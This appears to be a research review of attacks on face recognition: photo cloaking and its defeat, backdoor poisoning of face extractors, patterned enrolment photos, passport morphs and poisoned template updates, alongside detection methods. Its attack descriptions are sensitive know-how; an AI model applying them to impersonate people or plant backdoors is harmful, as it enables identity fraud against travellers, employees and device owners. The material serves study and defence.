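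Zhang and colleagues surveyed the field and found the same gap. Developers have mostly tested protective changes against operators who do little or nothing to counter them. They found that claims of protection most often fail against informed countermeasures, such as purification and retraining.

Parlayıcı and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of time, since they separated older extractors from newer ones. The newer extractors recognised many more of the altered photos, as the argument predicts, but the researchers' own method still hid about five in six photos when it accounted for alignment. Wang and colleagues' poor results on commercial services in 2025 also fit the argument, though we can't tell from them how much of the decline came from updates to the services.

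The evidence that an operator can defeat the protection by adapting to it is therefore stronger than the evidence that waiting for better extractors is enough. Two groups have shown that an operator with access to Fawkes and LowKey can undo most of their effect with little effort, by retraining the extractor or cleaning the photos. The newer comparisons are consistent with protection fading over time, but none tests photos that people altered in 2020 or 2021 against the leading extractors of 2026.

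### What users can still hope for

Fawkes's developers, Shan and colleagues, acknowledged in 2020 that the tool was not "future-proof" and that a later workaround could expose photos it had once protected. They also expected tools like theirs to improve along with face recognition. Ben Zhao, one of the developers, told the University of Chicago's computer science department that there might be short-term countermeasures, but that such tools would "continue to have a significant role" in the long run. This may be right about new photos, but improving the tool does not protect old ones.

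In one experiment, Shan and colleagues gave the operator an extractor with 20 passes of adversarial training, while the user's surrogate had three. The protection rate fell to 64%. It returned to 100% when the user allowed the changes to the photos to be more visible, with a DSSIM above 0.01 instead of the usual 0.007. But the user has to decide how visible to make the changes before posting, without knowing how resistant the operator's extractor will become.

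*SoK*, a survey whose authors include two of Fawkes's developers, goes further and concludes that no existing tool gives lasting protection, and that an operator who keeps adapting may always eventually defeat tools that poison the gallery. *SoK* still rates gallery poisoning as promising if users can alter every photo of themselves, and calls for changes with provable guarantees. The current version of *Ulixes* (2020), a paper on another photo-altering tool, accepts the argument and concludes that users need a method that doesn't rely on poisoning.

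A tool could make adaptation harder by choosing Alice's pattern with the help of a random number that only she knows. The operator could still run the software to make training examples, but training an extractor on patterns made with other numbers might not make hers ineffective. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues mention this possibility and call it an open problem. Fawkes already computes a different pattern for every photo, yet training on other people's patterns defeated it, so the secret would have to do more than make the patterns differ. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) uses a similar idea, tying the protection to a key that the user holds. Even if a secret made such training useless, the operator could wait for a better extractor, which might match the altered photos correctly without having been trained on any examples.

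The researchers acknowledge that the experiments behind the argument also have limits. The experiments used curated celebrity photos with correct names, and only one person at a time altered their photos. Both may have made the operator's task easier than it would be with a scraped gallery. Two other choices favoured the users. The faces were cropped and aligned before the tools altered them, so the changes didn't have to survive an unknown alignment step. The experiments also counted only the top match, although an investigator might read a list of 50.

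A user may also need protection only for a while. ICLR Blogposts reports that the paper's reviewers were reluctant to accept that no technical solution was possible. The commentary agrees with the researchers that people need laws against invasive face search, but it favours technical tools as a stopgap because laws take time and differ between countries. A tool that works on a shop's current system has some value for someone who wants to avoid being recognised by it this year. It is much less useful to someone who would be endangered by a match at any time, because the operator may also have kept the camera footage and could match it later.

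The operator also needs to have kept the photos, not just their embeddings. Otherwise Alice's old vectors stay in the wrong place until the operator scrapes her photos again, which is possible only if they are still online.

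## What happens when the extractor's own training set is poisoned?

An attacker may also be able to change the extractor g itself by changing the images used to train it, whereas altered selfies and decoys leave g unchanged. The attacker usually aims to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the image contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The extractor works normally on ordinary photos, so an operator who tests it on them sees nothing wrong. When two people who look nothing alike both show the trigger, the extractor gives them nearly the same embedding and the system matches them.

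Few operators could check for poisoning by looking at the training images. Unnervik (2024), in *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, describes a typical supply chain. One institution collects faces from the web and labels them automatically, a second downloads the collection and trains a network on it, and a third downloads the network and uses it. Anyone involved in the first two steps could add a backdoor, and the third institution may never see the images. Whoever supplies the finished network could also edit its weights directly, but poisoning the data requires less access.

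### How a pattern gets its own region

If an attacker adds the trigger to training photos of many different people and labels them all "Tom", the ArcFace loss pulls all these photos towards Tom's centre. The faces belong to different people, whom the rest of the training set labels correctly, so only the trigger consistently predicts the label "Tom". The network therefore learns to respond to the trigger strongly enough to outweigh the face. The margin presumably helps the attacker, because it packs the triggered photos as tightly as the photos of a real person.

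Tom's centre is in the final layer, which is removed after training. The rest of the network still responds to the trigger, and this also affects people who were never in the training set.

A simplified model shows how strong the response has to be. Suppose a photo's embedding before scaling is f + βu, where f is a vector of length 1 that depends on the face, u is a vector of length 1 that the trigger adds, and β is the strength of the response. If the faces of different people are perpendicular to each other and to u, then

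cosine between two people who both show the trigger = β² / (1 + β²)

cosine between one person's photos with and without the trigger = 1 / √(1 + β²)

With β = 1, the cosine between two strangers' photos is 0.50, and the cosine between each of those photos and the same person's ordinary photos is 0.71. With β = 2, these values are 0.80 and 0.45, so at a threshold of 0.8 the two strangers match each other but not their own ordinary photos.

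An attacker can use the trigger's region only if the gallery has a photo there. In an all-to-one attack, an insider enrols while showing the trigger, and anyone who shows it later matches the insider. On the circle, suppose triggered faces land near 250° and the insider's stored photo is at 250°. The stranger at 140° normally gets no match, but with the trigger he lands at, say, 253°, and the system returns the insider's name with a cosine of 0.999.

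Two other attacks don't need an insider. A one-to-one backdoor makes a specific person match a specific victim when the trigger is present. A master-face backdoor is meant to make anyone with the trigger match many enrolled people who have never shown the trigger themselves.

### Why tests on fixed-list classifiers don't carry over

Most research on face backdoors has used classifiers with a fixed list of names, where the trigger only has to give one name a higher score than the others. A nearest-neighbour system has no such list. Its result depends on where the triggered photo's embedding falls among those of people who weren't in the network's training set, and Tom may not be in the gallery.

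Classifiers also make poor extractors unless their training separates people by a margin. A network trained to distinguish only a few dozen people misses many ordinary matches when used as an extractor, and its backdoor often fails too. An operator would probably reject such a network for its poor accuracy.

Unnervik compared eight earlier attacks on face networks and found only one that researchers had tested fully on people outside the training set. That attack tampered with enrolment and used no poisoned training images.

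### False labels and correct ones

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of backdoors in face extractors, reported in *SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (not the 2021 *SoK* on tools against face recognition). They took clean extractors of five architectures, all trained with margin losses, and trained them further on poisoned data. Their attack needed control of only the data, whereas the only earlier all-to-one attack on extractors of this kind, according to the researchers, also needed control of the training loss.

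An attacker can label the poisoned photos in two ways. With false labels, the attacker adds the trigger to photos of many people and labels them all as one person, say Tom. With correct labels, the attacker adds the trigger only to photos of Tom. Someone who inspects the training set is less likely to notice the poisoning when the labels are correct, because no photo has the wrong name. But the network can already recognise Tom by his face, so it is less likely to learn the trigger.

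When the poisoned photos had false labels, all five architectures matched different people who both showed the trigger in 100% or nearly 100% of pairs. With correct labels, the match rate depended on the trigger. On the MobileFaceNet extractor, one trigger caused matches in at most 3.5% of pairs, another in 25–62% depending on the test photos, and a third in 100%. The third result is weak evidence about poisoning, because the researchers took that trigger from an attack designed for unpoisoned extractors. In a separate test, a pattern from the same attack caused matches in 97.1% of pairs on an unpoisoned MobileFaceNet.

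The backdoors mostly left ordinary accuracy intact. On the test set IJB-B, at a threshold that one in 1,000 pairs of different people would pass, the clean MobileFaceNet missed 7.3% of same-person pairs and the versions with false-label backdoors missed 7.6–8.5%. At a threshold that one in 10,000 would pass, the clean model missed 15.3% and the backdoored versions missed 17.6–20.1%, a difference that a careful buyer might notice. Another extractor, GhostFaceNet, became more accurate after the attack, presumably because the poisoned versions had received extra training. That training could also hide some of the accuracy loss caused by backdoors in the other comparisons.

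Le Roux and colleagues then lowered the share of poisoned images. The backdoor worked reliably until poisoned images were so rare that many training batches contained none, and then it failed almost completely. They suggest that the network forgets the trigger between the batches that contain it. They advise developers to train on large collections with many people and to limit the number of photos per person.

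The more reliable attack needs false labels, which also limits who can carry it out. The people who compile a data set decide which names its pictures get, but someone who only uploads pictures to the web usually doesn't.

### Matching many enrolled people at once

Master-face backdoors would be more dangerous because they need no insider, but they mostly failed. Several of the poisoned extractors had success rates of almost zero. The highest rate, 15.2%, came from GhostFaceNet on a test that pairs frontal photos with profiles. Part of that may be ordinary error, because the clean version of the network already misjudged 7.7% of the pairs in the same test.

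Geometry explains some of the difficulty. Suppose the embeddings of the enrolled people are all perpendicular to one another. The squares of a probe's cosines with them can't add up to more than 1, so if the probe reaches the threshold T with k people,

k ≤ 1/T²

If different people's embeddings were exactly perpendicular, one embedding could match at most four people at a threshold of 0.5, and only one at 0.8. Real embeddings are not exactly perpendicular, and an extractor that places different people closer together can let an attacker match more of them with one embedding. This fits the finding that master-face attacks worked best on the extractors that had trained least successfully.

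The failed attacks still left a usable backdoor. In one version, the researchers labelled the triggered photos with random names, hoping the extractors would associate the trigger with everybody. They didn't, but they still placed triggered photos of different people close together in the embedding space, so a trigger can get its own region without being tied to one name. When an insider also enrolled with the trigger, these extractors matched 95.5–100% of pairs.

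### Weaker results for one chosen victim

Unnervik's experiments on one-to-one backdoors were much less successful. He trained FaceNet with the ArcFace loss on about 500,000 photos of 10,575 people, choosing 16 of them to play the impostors and victims. Each of the 240 possible pairs got its own poisoned network. For an attack to count as a success, the network had to reach at least 80% on four measures:

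- accuracy on everyone's ordinary photos
- the share of the impostor's triggered photos that it named as the victim
- accuracy on the impostor's ordinary photos
- accuracy on the victim's ordinary photos

Only 94 of the 240 networks (39%) passed. Results varied greatly by victim. The attack worked in 73.3% of attempts on the three easiest victims and never worked on two others.

The last two measures matter because a network can learn the trigger but stop recognising one of the people involved. One person out of 10,575 is about 0.01% of the list, so overall accuracy would hardly change. Many papers report only overall accuracy and the success of the attack, and by those measures such a network would count as a success.

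These results don't contradict those of Le Roux and colleagues, because a one-to-one backdoor is harder to learn. The network has to respond to the trigger on only one person's face and still recognise that person without it, whereas with an all-to-one backdoor it can respond to the trigger on any face. Unnervik's attack also requires photos of both people in the training set, so it couldn't be used against Alice if she appears only in the gallery.

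### One poisoned model in a complete system

A complete system has other networks that an attacker could poison. One is the detector, which locates the face and its features before alignment. Some systems also have an antispoofer, which checks whether the camera sees a live person or, for example, a printed photo. Le Roux and colleagues combined two detectors, two antispoofers and five extractors into 20 pipelines, and tested 15 attack scenarios, each with one compromised network.

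They summarised each attack as a survival rate:

survival rate = share of faces found × share accepted as live × share of different-person pairs matched

The test photos showed 256 people and formed about 2.1 million pairs of photos of different people. The table covers one pipeline, which uses MobileFaceNet as the extractor. Each row gives results for the most successful version of an attack, except in the last column, which gives the result for the least successful version.

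| Poisoned network | Faces found | Accepted as live | Pairs matched | Survival rate | Lowest survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, made to misplace facial features | 97.4% | 97.6% | 98.3% | 93.4% | 7.8% |
| Detector, made to see faces that aren't there | 99.9% | 72.7% | 98.8% | 71.8% | 32.5% |
| Antispoofer | 94.2% | 97.7% | 89.6% | 82.5% | 0.2% |
| Extractor, false labels | 94.2% | 79.4% | 95.3% | 71.3% | 19.7% |
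| Extractor, correct labels | 94.2% | 79.4% | 92.2% | 69.0% | 0.8% |

A poisoned detector can do more damage than a poisoned extractor. If it misplaces the eyes, the alignment step produces a badly skewed crop. A clean extractor was not trained on such crops and maps those of different people to similar embeddings. If the detector reports a face where there is only a trigger, the system uses the trigger as the face of everyone who carries it.

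The researchers conclude that a single backdoor is enough to hijack a whole system. The best rates support this for some combinations of networks, but three features of the test make those rates hard to apply elsewhere.

The antispoofers worked badly. The clean antispoofer in this pipeline had an error rate of 2.8% when tested alone, but inside the pipeline it rejected 96.0% of live, unaltered faces, which would make the system unusable. The results also depended heavily on which antispoofer was used. Switching to the other one cut the survival rate of the most successful detector attack from 93.4% to 0.9%.

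A search of scraped photos usually has no liveness check. Without one, the product for one false-label trigger rises from 19.8% to about 97%, so the table could understate the threat a poisoned extractor poses to a shop camera's search.

The survival rate also counts each check only once, although both the insider and the attacker have to pass. This is reasonable if the insider has already enrolled. If both still had to pass, and their chances of passing were independent, the 19.8% rate would fall to about 4%.

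Some triggers caused false matches even on clean extractors. In the table's antispoofer row, 89.6% of different-person pairs matched on a clean extractor, and poisoning it with the same trigger raised this only to 95.3%. A less disruptive type of trigger gives better evidence of what poisoning does. With that type, 2.9% of pairs matched on the clean extractor and 97.8% on the poisoned one, but the survival rate was only 19.8% with the liveness check in place.

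The researchers also tried a physical object as the trigger, with ten people photographed over two days. About 70% of attempts succeeded when both photos were taken on the same day, but only about 20% when they were taken on different days. Partly covering the object or lighting it unevenly could also make the attack fail. An insider's stored photo may be months old, so an attacker should probably expect a success rate closer to 20%.

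### Looking for a backdoor in a finished extractor

Several well-known detection methods try to recover the trigger by searching for a small change that makes a network assign the same name to many different images. They treat an unusually small change as a sign of a backdoor. Unnervik points out that these methods need the layer that assigns names, which an extractor no longer has. A search could instead look for a change that maps different faces to the same point, but that point could be anywhere in the 512-dimensional embedding space. Other methods look for suspicious clusters among the training images, but an operator who downloaded the network doesn't have those images.

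Unnervik compared the weights of suspect networks with those of clean ones. He trained 30 clean networks, fitted a statistical model to the last layer of 18 of them, and used it to measure how unusual the other 12 clean networks and 22 backdoored ones were. The model's scores separated the two groups perfectly. But training had changed only the last layers of these networks, so any trace of the backdoor had to be in those layers.

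In a harder test, the networks were trained with the ArcFace loss, and training also changed an earlier layer. The test included 193 clean networks and 18 backdoored ones. The AUC, a standard detection score where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, was 1 in the easier test but between 0.45 and 0.78 in the harder one, depending on the layer. The method also requires the original clean training set and enough computing power to train many networks, which most operators lack.

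### Comparing two extractors

In *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024) proposed checking each photo as it arrives. The system runs the photo through two extractors, converts one embedding into the other's space, and measures the cosine between them. A low cosine means the two embeddings represent different people, possibly because one extractor has responded to a trigger.

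The conversion is a single matrix multiplication plus a constant vector:

converted embedding = W·e + c

The researchers fitted W and c in seconds on an ordinary graphics card, using about 13,000 face photos without names. A conversion this simple can work because different extractors arrange faces in much the same way, as the experiments with rotated embeddings also showed.

They tested the method on one-to-one backdoors in FaceNet. The results depend on how many false alarms the operator will accept:

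| Ordinary photos wrongly flagged | Triggered photos missed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0–12.8% |
| 1% | 0.6–49.3%, average 22.1% |
| 0.1% | 14.5–91.3% |

A border control that checks 10,000 travellers a day would get about 500 false alarms at the 5% setting. At 0.1% it would get about ten, but the system would often miss more than half of the triggered photos. Unnervik and colleagues call that setting unusable. They expect more effective backdoors to be easier to catch, because such backdoors move the embedding farther from the real face.

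The method can work even when both extractors have backdoors, as long as the backdoors are different. In tests of this case, it missed 2.0–3.6% of triggered photos at the 5% setting. It would fail if both extractors had the same backdoor, since both would then match the photo to the same wrong person. The researchers consider this difficult to arrange because the two networks can come from different suppliers. But suppliers often train on the same few public face collections, so one poisoned collection could affect both.

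Le Roux and colleagues suppose the method would also detect all-to-one backdoors, but did not test this. It seems likely, because a clean extractor would usually place the attacker near their real face and the poisoned one would place them in the trigger's region. The result would be harder to predict for a trigger that also disturbs the clean extractor.

### Removing the poisoned identity during training

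Developers can intervene earlier, during training. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that when they trained an extractor from scratch on false-label data, it learned the poisoned identity faster than it learned any real person's. A fixed pattern is easier to learn than a face seen in many poses and lighting conditions. Their defence, Early Identity Pruning, tracks how well the network recognises each training identity. Every 500 batches, it removes the identity the network has learned best, until ten are gone.

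On all five architectures, the poisoned identity was among those removed, and the attack's success rate had fallen to zero by about the 3,000th batch. The other nine identities had not been poisoned, but removing them from a set of thousands did not noticeably affect accuracy.

The defence covers fewer cases than the attacks. The researchers developed it for training from scratch, whereas their backdoored extractors began as clean networks that already recognised faces well. In such networks, the poisoned identity may not stand out as the one learned fastest. It may also be less conspicuous when the poisoned photos are correctly labelled. When photos with the trigger carry many different names, there is no single poisoned identity to remove, yet training on them still produced working all-to-one backdoors.

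An operator who downloads a finished extractor can't use this defence, but can replace the extractor. The backdoor is in the network's weights, so running the stored photos through a different extractor should again embed the insider's photo according to the face it shows. That won't help if the new extractor was trained on the same poisoned images, or if the trigger also disturbs clean extractors.

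## Can a poisoned enrolment photo let one person match as another?

An attacker can pass as someone else without changing the extractor. A sound extractor embeds whatever photo it receives, so a misleading reference photo produces a misleading stored vector. An insider can enrol while wearing a pattern that other people later copy to match as the insider. Two people can blend their faces into one photo that matches them both. If a system updates its references with the probes it accepts, an attacker can supply probes that move someone else's reference towards the attacker's face.

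All of these attacks need access to enrolment or to the camera. "Master faces", which match many people's references, need no poisoning. Paik, Kim and colleagues (2026) used them to raise impersonation rates within 30 tries to as much as 9.5 times what ordinary false matches would give (*Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*).

### A pattern worn at enrolment

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) calls its version of the insider attack the Facial Identity Backdoor Attack (FIBA). The insider is anyone entitled to enrol, such as a student or an employee.

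The attack works because extractors tell people apart mainly by a small part of the face. In tests, covering the eyes and nose in photos of different people made their embeddings much more alike, while covering the mouth or cheeks had less effect. A printed pattern over the eye region hides the features that distinguish the insider and adds strong features of its own, so the stored vector mostly reflects the pattern. Anyone who wears the pattern later gets a similar vector and matches the insider's record. A backdoor trained into the extractor has the same effect, but this attack works on an extractor that was never trained on the pattern.

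The attacker must control one enrolment and have a surrogate model to compute the pattern. They don't need photos of the people who will later use the pattern.

Chen and colleagues tested patterns for five insiders on 500 photos of other people, using six extractors and a cosine threshold of 0.35. They computed the patterns on one extractor, where every attempt succeeded. On the other five, the success rate was 92–100% for patterns computed from high-quality photos and 52–100% for patterns computed from photos in other collections. Without the pattern, at most 1.5% of comparisons matched.

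Poisoning the reference made a large difference. When the insider enrolled with an ordinary face and only the attacker wore a pattern, success on those five extractors ranged from 0.2% to 85.5%.

The researchers also tried five commercial services. In the tests with printed patterns, five volunteers acted as insiders and five others as attackers, making 25 pairs.

| Service | Pattern added digitally to all photos | Attacker wears printed pattern, insider uploads an edited photo | Both wear printed patterns |
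|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSoft | 100% | 96% | 96% |
| Face++ | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Alibaba | 99.6% | 60% | 56% |
| Tencent | 42.7% | 24% | 32% |
| Huawei | 18.6% | 16% | 8% |

Results also varied across three access-control devices with liveness checks. Attackers, who had up to three tries each, succeeded in all 25 pairs on one device and in five on another. For the third, the paper gives a success rate of 42% but a count of 13 out of 25, which would be 52%. When the attackers also wore face masks, they succeeded every time on all three devices, because the mask left little of the face visible except the pattern.

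Le Roux and colleagues re-tested FIBA on a complete system in their *SoK* on backdoors. The extractor matched nearly all pairs of different people who wore the pattern, but only 24.9% of the faces passed the liveness check, and the attack's overall success rate was 23.6%. This result doesn't show how well a good liveness check would work, because this was the faulty check that rejected nearly all ordinary live faces. It passed people wearing the pattern about six times as often as people without it.

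FIBA changes one record but not the extractor, so error rates for everyone else should stay the same. The insider may stop matching without the pattern, which could raise suspicion.

Chen and colleagues tried to remove the weakness by training an extractor to separate people who share a pattern. At first the similarity between those people fell. Then accuracy on ordinary faces dropped sharply, and the similarity rose again because the extractor was losing its ability to tell people apart.

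### One photo between two people

A morph is a single photo that blends two or more faces. If a passport office accepts one from an applicant, the applicant and an accomplice can both travel on the passport. NIST's guidance on morphs, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), explains that such a passport is genuine, so checks for forgery won't expose it.

The stored embedding of a morph lies between those of the two people. Suppose their average embeddings are perpendicular, as those of unrelated people roughly are in 512 dimensions, and the morph lands exactly halfway, 45° from each. If a probe is 38° from its person's average, as ArcFace's training photos typically were, in a direction perpendicular to the morph's, its cosine with the morph is

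cos 45° × cos 38° ≈ 0.56

Two ordinary photos of one person, about 52° apart on the same assumptions, have a cosine of about 0.62. The morph therefore scores only slightly lower than a genuine photo, and a threshold strict enough to reject it would also reject many genuine matches. Real morphs are less exact because the blending usually happens in the image, so the embedding may not be halfway between those of the two people.

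In practice, most morphs match both contributors. *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of making morphs from photos of 200 people. It tested them on three commercial systems, with thresholds set to accept about one in 1,000 pairs of different people. Depending on the method, 70.2–98.7% of the morphs matched both contributors on all three systems. On computer-generated faces, the range for seven methods was 55.8–74.0%.

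These figures use one probe per person, but people who share a passport have to pass many checks. With ten probes per person, 84.3% of the newest method's morphs still matched every probe on all three systems. However, the same image generator produced both the morphs and the probes, which probably made matching easier.

A low false match rate therefore does not protect against morphs, because it is measured on photos that each show only one person. Morphs also leave everyone else's error rates unchanged. The attacker needs an accomplice who is entitled to the document, and a photo that will convince an official as well as the matcher. This is easiest when the two people are of the same sex and of similar age and ethnicity.

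Morphs are less useful in a gallery search. If the accomplice already has an ordinary photo in the gallery, that photo will usually be closer to the accomplice's probe than the morph is, so the system will return the accomplice's real name.

People are already using morphs for identity fraud, according to NIST, but nobody knows how often. Ngan and Grother report that the known cases were discovered through ordinary border and immigration work.

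### Who takes the photo?

Both FIBA and morphing depend on the applicant controlling the reference photo. Ngan and Grother conclude that trusted photo capture would greatly reduce the threat from morphs. If staff take the photo, the applicant can't substitute an edited file, and staff can ask them to remove a pattern. This argument is based mainly on how the attacks work, not on trials. Supervised capture takes staff time and requires applicants to come in person, but it doesn't produce software alarms that someone has to investigate.

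Many systems lack this protection. In a survey by Chen and colleagues, people who had used face recognition said they were rarely supervised at enrolment or afterwards. Uploading a photo from home was common.

Automatic checks are a weaker substitute. Chen and colleagues recommend checking for image quality, liveness and patches at enrolment. But the quality checker that Le Roux and colleagues added to their system accepted 79.1% of faces wearing a FIBA pattern. They leave to future work the problem of finding poisoned embeddings already in a gallery.

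An attacker can also fool a live camera. *Ghost Attack* (2026) describes an optical illusion that combines a live face with a projected image of someone else. The resulting images passed face matching, morph detection and liveness checks together, with an acceptance rate of up to 32.75%. Staff standing beside the applicant would presumably notice the equipment, so the attack is a greater concern for unattended cameras than for supervised capture.

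### Detecting morphs

An agency that lets applicants supply their own photos can use software to look for morphs. Single-image detectors examine only the submitted photo, usually for traces of blending. Ngan and Grother report that these detectors work well on the kinds of morph they were trained on, but often very poorly on others. Differential detectors compare the submitted photo with a trusted live one and are more consistent across kinds of morph. A border gate has a live photo to compare, but a passport office handling postal applications may not.

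Printing and scanning can hide the traces of morphing. In *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) tested eight single-image detectors, all trained on digital images, on 204 genuine photos and 5,483 morphs. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of genuine photos wrongly flagged equals the share of morphs missed. The average rose from 11.0% on digital files to 41.9% after printing and scanning at 600 dots per inch. The best detector's rate rose from 1.1% to 7.3%. Another detector's rate rose from 5.1% to 77.5%, so it generally rated genuine photos as more suspicious than morphs.

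The morphs remained effective after being printed and scanned. Across four extractors, including ArcFace and MagFace, the match rate was 70.8–98.6% for digital morphs and 81.2–99.5% for printed and scanned ones. At the threshold used, one in 1,000 pairs of different people would match. Paulo and colleagues suggest that printing smooths away the fine traces that detectors rely on but preserves the broader features that identify a face. They used only one printer, so other equipment might give different error rates.

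As with the detector for altered photos, most alarms will be false if morphs are rare. Suppose ten of 100,000 passport applications contain morphs. With an error rate of 1.1%, a detector would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 1,100 genuine photos. At 7.3%, it would flag about 7,300. At 41.9%, it would flag nearly 42,000 and miss about four morphs.

The agency can raise the detector's threshold until its staff can handle the alarms, but more morphs will then get through. Ngan and Grother note that a morph detector at an automatic border gate also increases the number of travellers the gate wrongly rejects. An agency might compensate by making the face match less strict, but it would then admit more impostors.

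NIST's *FATE MORPH* evaluation now includes "demorphing", in which an algorithm tries to recover the original faces from a morph. It also lists a 2022 report on using gallery searches to detect morphs. Such a search could help if both people in the morph are enrolled, because the submitted photo might then match both of them.

### References that update themselves

Faces change, so some systems store accepted probes as new references. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic studied how an attacker could exploit this on a device that verifies its owner, as Apple's Face ID does. The attacker wears coloured glasses that move the embedding of their face close enough to the owner's for the system to accept it. The system then stores that embedding, which makes it easier for the attacker to be accepted next time with a less altered face.

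Suppose a phone stores two photos of Alice, at 10° and 20° on the circle, and compares probes with their average, 15°. It accepts anything within about 37°, a cosine of 0.8, and adds it to the average. The attacker, Ed, has an ordinary face at 85°, far outside the limit. He presents four altered probes:

| Accepted probe | Distance from the average before the update | New average | Distance to Ed's ordinary face | Distance to Alice's usual probe (15°) |
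|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 15° | 70° | 0° |
| 51° | 36° | 27° | 58° | 12° |
| 62° | 35° | 36° | 49° | 21° |
| 71° | 35° | 43° | 42° | 28° |
| 79° | 36° | 49° | 36° | 34° |

Each probe is just within the limit when Ed presents it. After the fourth probe, the phone accepts his ordinary face and still accepts Alice's, so she has no reason to enrol again. If the phone compared each face with the closest stored photo instead of an average, one altered probe would have been enough, because Ed's face is only 34° from the probe at 51°.

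Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, with ten enrolment photos per victim. They assumed that the attacker could reach the camera repeatedly, had one photo of the victim and knew the extractor. They counted an attack as successful if the system accepted more than half of the attacker's ordinary photos. The ranges cover three extractors.

| Matching rule | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
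|---|---|---|---|
| Average of stored photos | 1–4% | 9–20% | 77–97% |
| Closest stored photo | 38–61% | 93–98% | 95–100% |
| Trained boundary around the owner's photos | 6–9% | 35–54% | 81–94% |

The attack was faster when the system gave recent photos more weight. It succeeded much less often, at rates of 5–30% after ten attempts, when the attacker computed the glasses on a different extractor. In most failures, the system never accepted an altered probe.

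Poisoning barely changed how often the system rejected the owner or accepted strangers, though the system accepted slightly more strangers with the trained boundary. This depends on keeping the old photos. In earlier research, a system that discarded them rejected the owner more than 40% of the time after five poisoned updates.

### Checking the direction of updates

Poisoned updates all pull towards the attacker's face, whereas the owner's own photos vary in many directions. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore compare each new photo with the one before. If c is the average of the owner's stored photos and x₁ and x₂ are two successive updates, the check computes

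cosine of the angle between (x₁ − c) and (x₂ − c)

A high value means that both updates pull the same way, and the system removes them.

The researchers compared poisoned updates with over a million legitimate ones. The equal error rate was 5.4–7.9%, depending on the extractor. It rose to 11.3–14.6% for owners in glasses or sunglasses, which also move embeddings in a consistent direction. A false alarm discards an update without locking the owner out, but the stored photos may then not reflect a real change in appearance.

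With averaged photos, the check caught over 99% of attacks at the second poisoned update, when the system still accepted less than 6% of the attacker's ordinary photos. This is better than expected from the equal error rate, perhaps because the earliest poisoned updates are especially consistent in direction.

The check offers less protection in systems that use the closest stored photo. It works by comparing two updates, but in these systems 38–61% of attackers needed only one, so they could have used the device before the check could run. A system can avoid waiting for a second update by asking for a PIN or password before it stores a new photo, as Windows Hello did at the time of the study.
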